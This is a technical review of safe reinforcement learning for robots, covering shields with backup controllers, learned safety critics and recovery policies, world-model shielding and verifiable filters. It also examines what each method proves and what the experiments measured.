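*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and Tomlin, 2017) computes the safe region and the overriding controller with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The shield intervenes near the edge of the safe region and when new observations reduce confidence in the model. A real quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, even though the shield modeled it as a point mass. The quadrotor also retreated from a strong disturbance introduced during flight. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

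### Checking one action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli combine a learned model with a fixed backup controller and an arbitrary learned policy. At each step, their shield does the following:

1. It represents the current state as a small ellipsoid, because the sensors are slightly noisy.
2. It predicts the ellipsoid that follows the learned policy's action.
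3. It predicts further ellipsoids under the backup controller, up to N steps ahead.
4. It executes the learned policy's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the backup controller's invariant set. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action.

The shield treats each predicted state as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each state variable. If a variable must stay between a and b, the test requires

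a ≤ μ − zσ and μ + zσ ≤ b.

The number z depends on the acceptable risk per step and is 3.82 by default. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts that a vehicle will stop 1 metre from a wall. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, the ellipsoid extends 0.76 metres towards the wall, and the action passes. If it is 0.3 metres, the ellipsoid extends 1.15 metres, and the action fails. The same action may pass later, when the model has more data.

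The data come first from a batch of random experience and then from the shielded agent's own experience. The agent improves its policy without the shield, in simulated runs of 16 steps inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without damaging anything. A simulated run ends as soon as it becomes unsafe, so the agent gains nothing from later steps.

### The guarantee over many steps

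If the shield accepts only actions with a risk of at most ε_t at step t, then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T.

This is a union bound, which holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The rest of the proof follows the one for exact models, except that after each accepted action the backup controller is only guaranteed to bring the system back with probability at least 1 − ε_t.

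The theorem requires the system to start in a set that is invariant under the backup controller. The dynamics must be smooth, and any disturbances must stay within known limits. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within its stated bounds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The predicted states must be close enough to normally distributed that the ellipsoids contain them with the required probability.

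The last condition is doubtful in some of the tests. This shield ignores any departure from a normal distribution, whereas the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues allow for every approximation error. Goodall and Belardinelli tested for normality with 5,000 simulated samples at each prediction step. The samples mostly passed for the cart with a pole, but in the obstacle tasks they failed at every step from the twelfth onwards. A test with 5,000 samples also gives little information about events with a probability of one in 10,000, which the shield has to exclude.

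The formula for z also covers only one limit at one time step. A cart with a pole has upper and lower limits on both position and angle, and the shield checks them at many future steps. The true risk of accepting an action could therefore be several times the nominal risk.

### Two figures that need correcting

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid sampling because ruling out rare failures takes too many simulations. They use Bastani and colleagues' formula to calculate that a shield would need about 46,000 simulations for a risk of 10⁻⁵ and 99% confidence. That is actually the figure for a risk of 10⁻⁴. The correct figure for 10⁻⁵ is about 460,000, which strengthens their argument. Their own method needs only a slightly larger z for a smaller risk, about 4.3 for 10⁻⁵ compared with 3.7 for 10⁻⁴.

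The same confusion affects the safety guarantees, which the paper also attributes to a risk of 10⁻⁵ per step. At that risk, the probability of staying safe for a whole episode is at least 99.8% for 200 steps and 99% for 1,000. The paper lists 98% for the cart-pole and obstacle tasks, which last 200 steps, and 90% for two tasks that last 1,000. These figures match a risk of 10⁻⁴, which is also the default in the list of settings. The two road tasks last up to 200 steps and are listed at 99%, which matches neither risk.

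At 10⁻⁴ per step, the guarantee allows up to one failure in 50 episodes of 200 steps. The per-step risks add up to 50% over the cart-pole training, which lasted about 5,000 steps, and to 100% over the 10,000 steps of training on some other tasks. The actual risk may be much lower, since most actions are not close to the limit, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Designers can limit the total tolerance by shrinking ε_t over time, as Goodall and Belardinelli suggest. With a total of 5% and their schedule, the tolerance at the 10,000th step is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which requires a z of about 6.5. The calculation is no slower, but it relies on the normal distribution being accurate for extremely rare events.

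### Results on ten tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with two that used the exact dynamics, ordinary model predictive shielding and Banerjee and colleagues' version with a planner. They also tested two methods that only limit expected cost, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training. The table shows average returns at the end of training for five of the tasks, with the probability of a violation in brackets. The three shields had no violations in these final tests.

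| Task | Learned dynamics | Exact dynamics | Exact dynamics and planner | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (0%) | 188.0 (9%) |
| Balance it while moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (2%) | 171.0 (19%) |
| Drive out of a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.5%) | 73.2 (12%) |
| Get past an obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (6%) | 34.2 (100%) |
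| Keep to a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (3%) | 22.9 (100%) |

Among the methods without violations, the shield with learned dynamics had the highest return in five of the ten tasks and tied for the highest in two. Some of these leads are smaller than the variation between the five training runs. The shield still roughly matched the shields that knew the exact dynamics, even though the researchers tested those without disturbances or sensor noise. When the cart had to move, all three shields had far lower returns than the constrained methods, which took more risk.

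On the basic cart-pole task, the shielded agent reached the best possible return with less than a tenth of the experience that the constrained methods needed. But those methods started without a backup controller, so they were solving a harder problem. The agent's policy could still be unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on.

The final results leave out violations from early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. A Gaussian process has to estimate its length scale from data, and with little data it can be overconfident. In the braking example, a length scale of 16 m/s instead of 4 would reduce the standard deviation at 14 m/s from 0.50 to 0.24 without any new measurements. The shield would then accept actions it should reject. Koller and colleagues suggest that it is safer to collect the first data inside the safe region, where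 the backup controller works even if the model is poor.

Speed is another obstacle to using the shield on a real machine. Checking one cart-pole action took about 1.7 seconds with a 20-step recovery and 6.5 seconds with a 100-step recovery, which is too slow to balance a real pole. Sampling 5,000 recoveries was much slower, taking about 36 and 116 seconds respectively.

### A robot that never got to hop

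The largest test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables and three motors. The robot earns one point for every step it stays upright and more for moving forward. With the shield, it scored exactly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps and never fell. But the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

This happened because the backup controller could stabilize the robot only very close to one posture. Its invariant set was therefore tiny compared with the range of movement in hopping, and nearly every state the robot encountered looked unrecoverable. A better model of the dynamics would not have helped much, because the backup controller could not recover from those states. The two shields with exact dynamics also scored exactly 1,000.

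Even this small set was not proven to be invariant. Goodall and Belardinelli enlarged a candidate set step by step and tested each version with 256 simulated runs. The theorem assumes that a run has zero risk of leaving the set, but 256 successful runs show only that the risk is below about 1.8%, with 99% confidence, by the sampling formula of Bastani and colleagues.

### The model inside the backup controller

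Goodall and Belardinelli used the dynamics to design the backup controllers, although they describe the dynamics as unknown. For the cart with a pole, they calculated the controller from a linear approximation of the equations of motion near the balance point. They used software to compute the invariant set, accounting for disturbances and sensor noise. For Hopper, they obtained the linear approximation from the simulator. They replaced the exact model with the learned one in the recovery test, but not in designing the controller that the test relies on.

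This knowledge can be much less than a full model. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that most models are accurate near the balance point and get worse further away, so a rough model may be enough for a first controller. Designers need to know even less about a vehicle that can stop safely. In the obstacle tasks, the backup controller was a brake, and designers mainly needed to know that it could bring the agent to a stop from top speed within 20 or 40 steps. An operator with an older controller that has kept a plant stable for years can use it without writing down any equations.

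A shield is unsafe if its supposed invariant set is not invariant, however accurately the model predicts the recovery. Suppose designers assume that a stopped vehicle with its brakes on will stay where it is, but the vehicle stops on a slope too steep for its brakes. The test predicts only how the vehicle gets to a stop, so it accepts the action, and the vehicle then rolls into a wall. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable controller and safe region are difficult to find for general systems.

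### Learning in one continuous run

Many learning methods assume that someone resets the machine after each episode, which may be impossible for a drone in flight. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the machine starts in a known safe region and can always return to it. The machine can keep exploring without actually returning.

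The algorithm from Prajapat and colleagues chooses a plan that is safe under every model compatible with the data and that, under at least one of those models, reaches a state where the dynamics are still uncertain. The agent learns about the dynamics either by taking a measurement in that state or, if it ends up elsewhere, from the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent eventually performs almost as well as possible and stays safe throughout with high probability. They demonstrated the algorithm on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects.

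The theorem requires a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are, and the noise limits how accurately the agent can learn. The theorem also covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If every path from a known manoeuvre to a better one passes through unsafe manoeuvres, the agent will never discover the better one.

### A cautious policy instead of a stabilizing controller

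A controller that only brings a machine to rest can keep it safe but doesn't help with the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* replaces it with a "policy prior", a cautious policy that can already do the task to some extent. Designers can train this policy in an imperfect simulator or on previously recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a better policy on the real system and switches to the cautious one when continuing with the new one looks too risky.

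The switch depends on both costs and uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what will follow if the agent takes this action and then uses the cautious policy. Leaving out the discount on later costs, the agent may continue if

cost so far + expected future cost + λ × total model uncertainty < d,

where d is the cost limit and λ is the weight of the uncertainty. Suppose d is 1, the cost so far is 0.3, the expected future cost is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. If the uncertainties along the predicted path add up to 0.6, the total is 0.8 and the agent continues. If they add up to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

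The agent practises in a learned model, where a run ends whenever the agent would switch to the cautious backup policy. It then receives a conservative estimate of the reward that the backup policy would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to find ways to earn more without triggering the switch. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, since data from those states can help prove that more policies are safe.

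With high probability, the expected cost provably stays within the limit in every episode, including during learning. Like other limits on expected cost, this one permits individual failures. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model the designers initially consider possible, and that its expected cost in every state is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

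The experiments used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed, so the proof does not cover these tests exactly. In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy with different physics from those the agent later faced. For a race car, for example, the first model left out how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five. It did at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit.

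The experiments also included training a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres, with a new command 60 times a second. In five training runs, the car ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a slow touch counted for much less than a fast crash. The car could therefore have touched a tyre and still stayed within the limit.

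Another experiment compared two backups, the cautious policy and a simple brake. A simulated robot had learned to reach a large goal and now had to reach a goal half that size. With the brake, the robot stayed within the cost limit but learned more slowly than with the cautious policy. When its new policy started from scratch instead of from the cautious one, the robot did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup. A good prior policy therefore helps the agent find rewards as well as avoid danger.

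*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from May 2026, avoids the uncertainty penalty, which can make the agent too cautious. It draws a number of possible models from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to keep the expected cost within the limit in each of them. This protects the real system if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. To guarantee that, designers may need an enormous number of samples. With n state variables, the chance that one sample is close enough is at least

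exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)),

where B limits how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required accuracy increases. With n = 4, B = 2 and φ = 1, this chance is about six in a million, so 99% confidence takes about 750,000 samples. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot. Their theorem still requires the initial knowledge to be good enough to certify at least one safe policy before learning begins.

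## Filters and recovery policies learned from experience

The shields in the previous section all relied on a backup controller or cautious policy that designers already trusted. Designers may have no such controller or policy for a robot that must take a milk carton out of a full fridge, and they may be unable to model how the other items would move. The robot then has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous and how to get out of danger.

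### Estimating the risk of an action

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of a later failure after a given action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. This works like Q-learning with failures in place of rewards, so it needs only recorded steps and no transition probabilities.

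The discount γ gives more weight to nearer failures. If a crash is certain in k steps, the correct value is γᵏ. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold for a dangerous action was 0.3. A crash that is certain in five steps has a value of 0.33, above the threshold, but at six steps the value is 0.26 and the action passes. The threshold therefore doesn't limit the chance of a crash to 30%. A larger γ lets the critic detect danger earlier, but if γ is too large, high estimates spread so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

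The estimate also depends on what the agent does next. The probabilistic shields described earlier calculate the risk of an action if the agent then acts as safely as possible, whereas this critic estimates the risk if the agent keeps following its current policies. If those policies are bad at avoiding obstacles, more actions look dangerous.

### Handing over to a learned recovery policy

Recovery RL trains a task policy to earn rewards and a separate recovery policy to reduce Q_risk. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then learns from the action it proposed. When it learned from the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task.

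The recovery policy can be a neural network that picks low-risk actions directly, or a planner that uses a learned model of the dynamics. The planner did much better in tasks where a robot had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

A safety critic learns about danger from failures, which must either appear in earlier data or occur during training. If the data contain no failures, c is always 0, and an estimate of zero risk everywhere fits the equation perfectly.

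For Recovery RL, many of them happened on purpose. In the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the robot's gripper towards the target and added random movements near it. They did the same kind of steering with a real surgical robot that had to avoid printed obstacles:

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure |
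|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 8,000 | 455 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Pulling out a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

After this preparation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on the real robot. These ratios leave out the failures in the table, although the competing methods that used a safety critic received the same data. Performance was much worse without the preparation. For the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, which would include about 18 failures if failures were as common as in the full dataset.

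Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which part of the system was at fault when the agent failed. In the maze, the recovery policy was in control in more than 80% of failures, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent could not escape it, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the real robot, the recovery policy was in control in none of the failures, which means the critic had missed the danger. The researchers suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a human supervisor instead.

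*SafeExplorer* (2026) measured the effect of an unreliable recovery policy. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy succeeded only 70 to 91% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% on two other robots. A version of Recovery RL and two other methods failed on Ant, with between 38,000 and 55,000 falls. The robot kept getting into dangerous states that it could not recover from and never learned to avoid.

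People can demonstrate recovery so that the robot does not have to discover it. For *SEVI* (2026), operators remotely controlled robots to recover from near-failures, recording 150 recoveries for each simulated task and 200 on real hardware. These demonstrations do not require the robot to fail, but someone has to bring it close to failure.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume that the agent receives nothing except a signal when it has failed. They state that "0 failures is impossible" in that case, and try to keep the number low by making the critic overestimate risk. Their training minimizes

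α · (average risk estimate for recorded actions − average for actions the policy would choose) + prediction error.

The first part, weighted by α, raises the estimates for actions that the policy favours but the agent has rarely tried.

The agent draws actions from its policy until one has an estimated risk below a threshold. If 100 draws produce none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

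(1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the acceptable chance of failure in an episode and V is the recent failure rate. If the agent has been failing more often than χ allows, the threshold is negative. No probability can meet it, so the agent always takes the least risky of its draws.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability, the chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γm/(1 − γ)².

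Here ζ is the error in measuring V, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ limits how much one update can change the policy. The number m is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy's choices cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400m. Even if m is 0.01, this term is 14. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit is useless unless the overestimate is large enough to cancel this term.

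They also prove that if χ shrinks at a suitable rate, total failures grow at most with the square root of the agent's experience, so a hundred times as much experience raises the limit on failures tenfold.

In simulated robot tasks, this method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures still occurred with χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate at the start of training and could not reliably overestimate dangers the agent had never encountered.

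### Looking for danger in imagined futures

A critic summarizes everything that may happen after an action in one number. An agent can instead learn a model and simulate what happens. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects, combining predicted futures with a recovery policy trained beforehand.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield of this kind for Atari games. It uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model. The world model compresses the images on the screen into a short description, called the latent state, and predicts how this description will change. Designers don't need to supply any dynamics, only labels that show whether the current state breaks a rule. Before each action, the shield does the following:

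1. It simulates 512 futures that start with the proposed action and continue with the task policy for 15 steps.
2. It uses safety critics to estimate the risk beyond those steps, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.
3. It executes the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe, so no more than five may end badly.
4. Otherwise, it executes an action from a learned safe policy, which trains in the world model to minimize violations and ignores the reward.

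The nominal limit on risk is 10%, and the rest of the margin allows for sampling error. If the simulations used the true dynamics, 512 samples would give more than 99.9% confidence that the estimate is within 9 percentage points of the true risk. For a learned model, the corresponding theorem gives only about 75% confidence. It also requires the model's next-state probabilities to differ from the true ones by no more than 0.003 in total in every state, for a look-ahead of 30 steps. In a small grid world with four actions and four possible outcomes per move, another theorem in the paper requires about 11 million trials of each action in a single state to reach such accuracy with 95% confidence.

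This test also differs from the recoverability test in model predictive shielding because it simulates the task policy instead of the backup controller. A bad result shows that the agent is heading for an unsafe state, but not whether the backup policy can still prevent it. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) therefore states that safety after the hand-over depends on the backup policy having converged (finished learning).

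The table shows the violations during 10 million steps of training, with one run per game:

| Game | What the agent must avoid | DreamerV3 alone | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Being hit or overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | Leaving the court or shooting too early | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 |
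| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, and the best scores were about as good or better. But in Enduro, an ordinary learning algorithm without a shield had only 108,000 violations. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn the model, the critics and the safe policy from scratch. Even 10,936 violations would be far too many for a real machine.

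### When the imagined future is wrong

A world model can be wrong about the situations a shield needs to predict. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter computed entirely inside a world model, with a learned classifier to recognize failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which a world model, faced with a situation unlike its training data, predicted that a robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions can miss even kinds of failure that were in its data.

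Designers can train several models and treat a situation as unsafe when the models' predictions disagree. However, *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that uncertainty signals may miss the errors that compromise safety. The paper's filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow and becomes more cautious if they differ. This catches errors that the models share, but only after they occur.

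Neither approach helps if the latent state leaves out something that matters for safety. If a robot carries cups and its latent state is the same for a full cup and an empty one, the filter must make the same decision for both, so it either blocks a harmless movement of the empty cup or lets the full one spill. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this causes.

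### Staying where the model is reliable

Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm that Eisele and colleagues developed, treats uncertainty itself as something to avoid. It works directly with measured quantities such as position and speed. Each round has four steps:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state from all the data so far. A state and action belong to the "certain set" if the networks' disagreement leaves little uncertainty about what follows.
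2. Train a safety filter in simulated runs inside this model. The filter earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and in the certain set. Leaving the certain set costs 100 points and ends the run, just as a failure does.
3. Train the task policy with the filter in place, using both simulated runs and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add the real steps to the data and start again.

With more data, the networks agree in more places, so the certain set grows and the next filter can permit more. The agent has to reach the edge of the set to extend it, much like the rover that measures slopes at the edge of its safe area. The rover relied on a known limit on how quickly the slope could change, but Dyna-SAuR has no such limit, so its safety depends on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong.

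The filter sets a boundary on the allowed actions, and the agent executes the allowed action closest to the one it proposed. For a cart that can be pushed with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the filter outputs a number u. The sign of u gives a direction, and the force in that direction must be at least 2|u| − 1. If u is 0.75, the force to the right must be at least 0.5. If u is 0.25, the limit is −0.5, which rules out only pushes to the left harder than 0.5. A small penalty on the size of u keeps the filter from being stricter than necessary.

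The filter must handle any action the task policy proposes, so it trains against a mixture of the previous task policy and random actions. Many simulated runs start shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter has the most to learn. Others start in high-reward states, where unnecessary restrictions would do the most harm.

### CartPole and Walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without leaving the track or letting the pole tilt more than 0.42 radians (about 24 degrees). In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk without falling or jumping too high.

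On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed. On both CartPole and Walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the three methods it was compared with. It earned the highest rewards of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. A method that learned a similar model from the same initial data but had no safety filter earned more on both tasks. Comparing the two shows that the initial data alone did not prevent the failures.

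The researchers also compared the model's predictions with the true dynamics during one CartPole run. After each of the first five rounds of model training, they checked about 210,000 combinations of state and action in each of two sections of the state space. Every combination in the certain set had an error below 0.01. This supports the central assumption for CartPole, but the sections covered only states with the pole upright and still or the cart central and still. The paper reports no such check for Walker, where feet hitting the ground make the motion change abruptly. Walker's certain set also grew less, and its rewards levelled off.

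### What the failure count leaves out

The count starts only after Dyna-SAuR has received its initial data. These data came from a standard pole-balancing controller for CartPole and a partly trained walking policy for Walker. Designing the CartPole controller normally requires an approximate model of the cart. The researchers collected the data "without safety constraints", adding noise to every action and replacing every second one with a random action. They do not report how many failures occurred during collection.

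CartPole needed 30,000 initial steps, fewer than one round of training. Walker needed 4 million, as many as a hundred rounds, which is at least 8,000 episodes of at most 500 steps each. A real robot that takes 50 actions a second would have to walk for about 22 hours with half its actions random. Any falls while it learned the walking policy would be additional.

The comparison is still reasonably fair, because the other methods received either the same data or the same number of uncounted steps. However, the hundredfold reduction applies only to the second stage of learning. Eisele and colleagues note that Dyna-SAuR does not use the original controllers while learning, and that records from any other policy could replace the controllers' data. But Walker requires data that densely cover its possible actions, which a careful operator's records would probably not do.

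### A learned filter that can be checked

Another approach is to learn a filter with a structure simple enough to verify afterwards. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predictive filter of the kind that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used on their quadrotor. For a linear system, such a filter plans by solving a quadratic program,

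minimize ½yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where x is the current state and y the planned sequence of actions. P and q express how closely the plan should follow the proposal. Designers normally calculate H, W and b from the equations of motion. Yin and colleagues instead learn them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every violation and for unnecessary corrections. The filter therefore also learns from violations, which in their experiments happened in simulation.

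The finished filter can be certified by searching for a counterexample, which is a state x in a chosen safe set and a proposed action that together take the next state out of the set despite the filter. If none exists, the filter keeps the system safe from then on. Finding the worst case exactly is hard, but a computer can calculate a lower bound on the remaining margin. If that bound is not negative, the filter is proven safe.

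This check has several requirements:

- The system must be linear, and the designers must know its matrices A and B, which give the next state as Ax + Bu.
- Flat boundaries must enclose the safe set.
- The filter must solve its quadratic program fully, although a small number of solver iterations, such as ten, was enough for good performance in practice.

The filter therefore needs no model to learn or operate, but the certificate requires an exact one. Designers also have to find a suitable safe set. In one test system, position and speed both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and each step added the speed to the position. From a position of 0.5 and a speed of 0.5, the next position is 1.0 whatever the filter does. The full range of allowed states cannot pass the check, so designers would have to find a smaller set that excludes states from which a violation is unavoidable.

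Yin and colleagues do not report calculating a certificate for any of their filters. They tested the filters over 100 episodes in each setting and saw no violations, even when strong noise in the commands made an unfiltered cart-pole system break its limits on 85% of steps. But 100 safe episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence. The theorem would also not apply to the simulated cart-pole system, because it was nonlinear.

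### What is proved and what is measured

| Method | Source of knowledge about danger | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | Deliberate failures, then training | No safety guarantee | 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure in simulation |
| Conservative safety critics | Failures in training | Limits on failures, if the critic overestimates risk enough | Failure rate up to 50% lower |
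| Approximate model-based shielding | Labelled violations in training | Accuracy of the risk estimate, if the model is nearly exact | 21% to 97% fewer violations than DreamerV3 alone |
| Dyna-SAuR | Known failure states and initial data | A minimum expected time before the agent leaves the safe and certain set | At least 100 times fewer failures after the initial data |
| Learned predictive filter | Violations in training | A certificate, if the system is linear and known | No violations in tests after training |

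The proof for Dyna-SAuR uses the filter's expected score, Q, to give a lower bound on the average time before the agent leaves the set. With the usual discount of 0.99, a score of 90 out of a possible 100 implies an average of at least 298 steps. This bound holds inside the learned model and for the true value of Q, but the software has only a neural network's estimate of Q. Some runs can also be very short even when the average is 298 steps.

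Only the square-root limit for conservative critics covers every failure from the start of training, but it leaves out a constant factor, so designers cannot use it to calculate how many machines they would lose.
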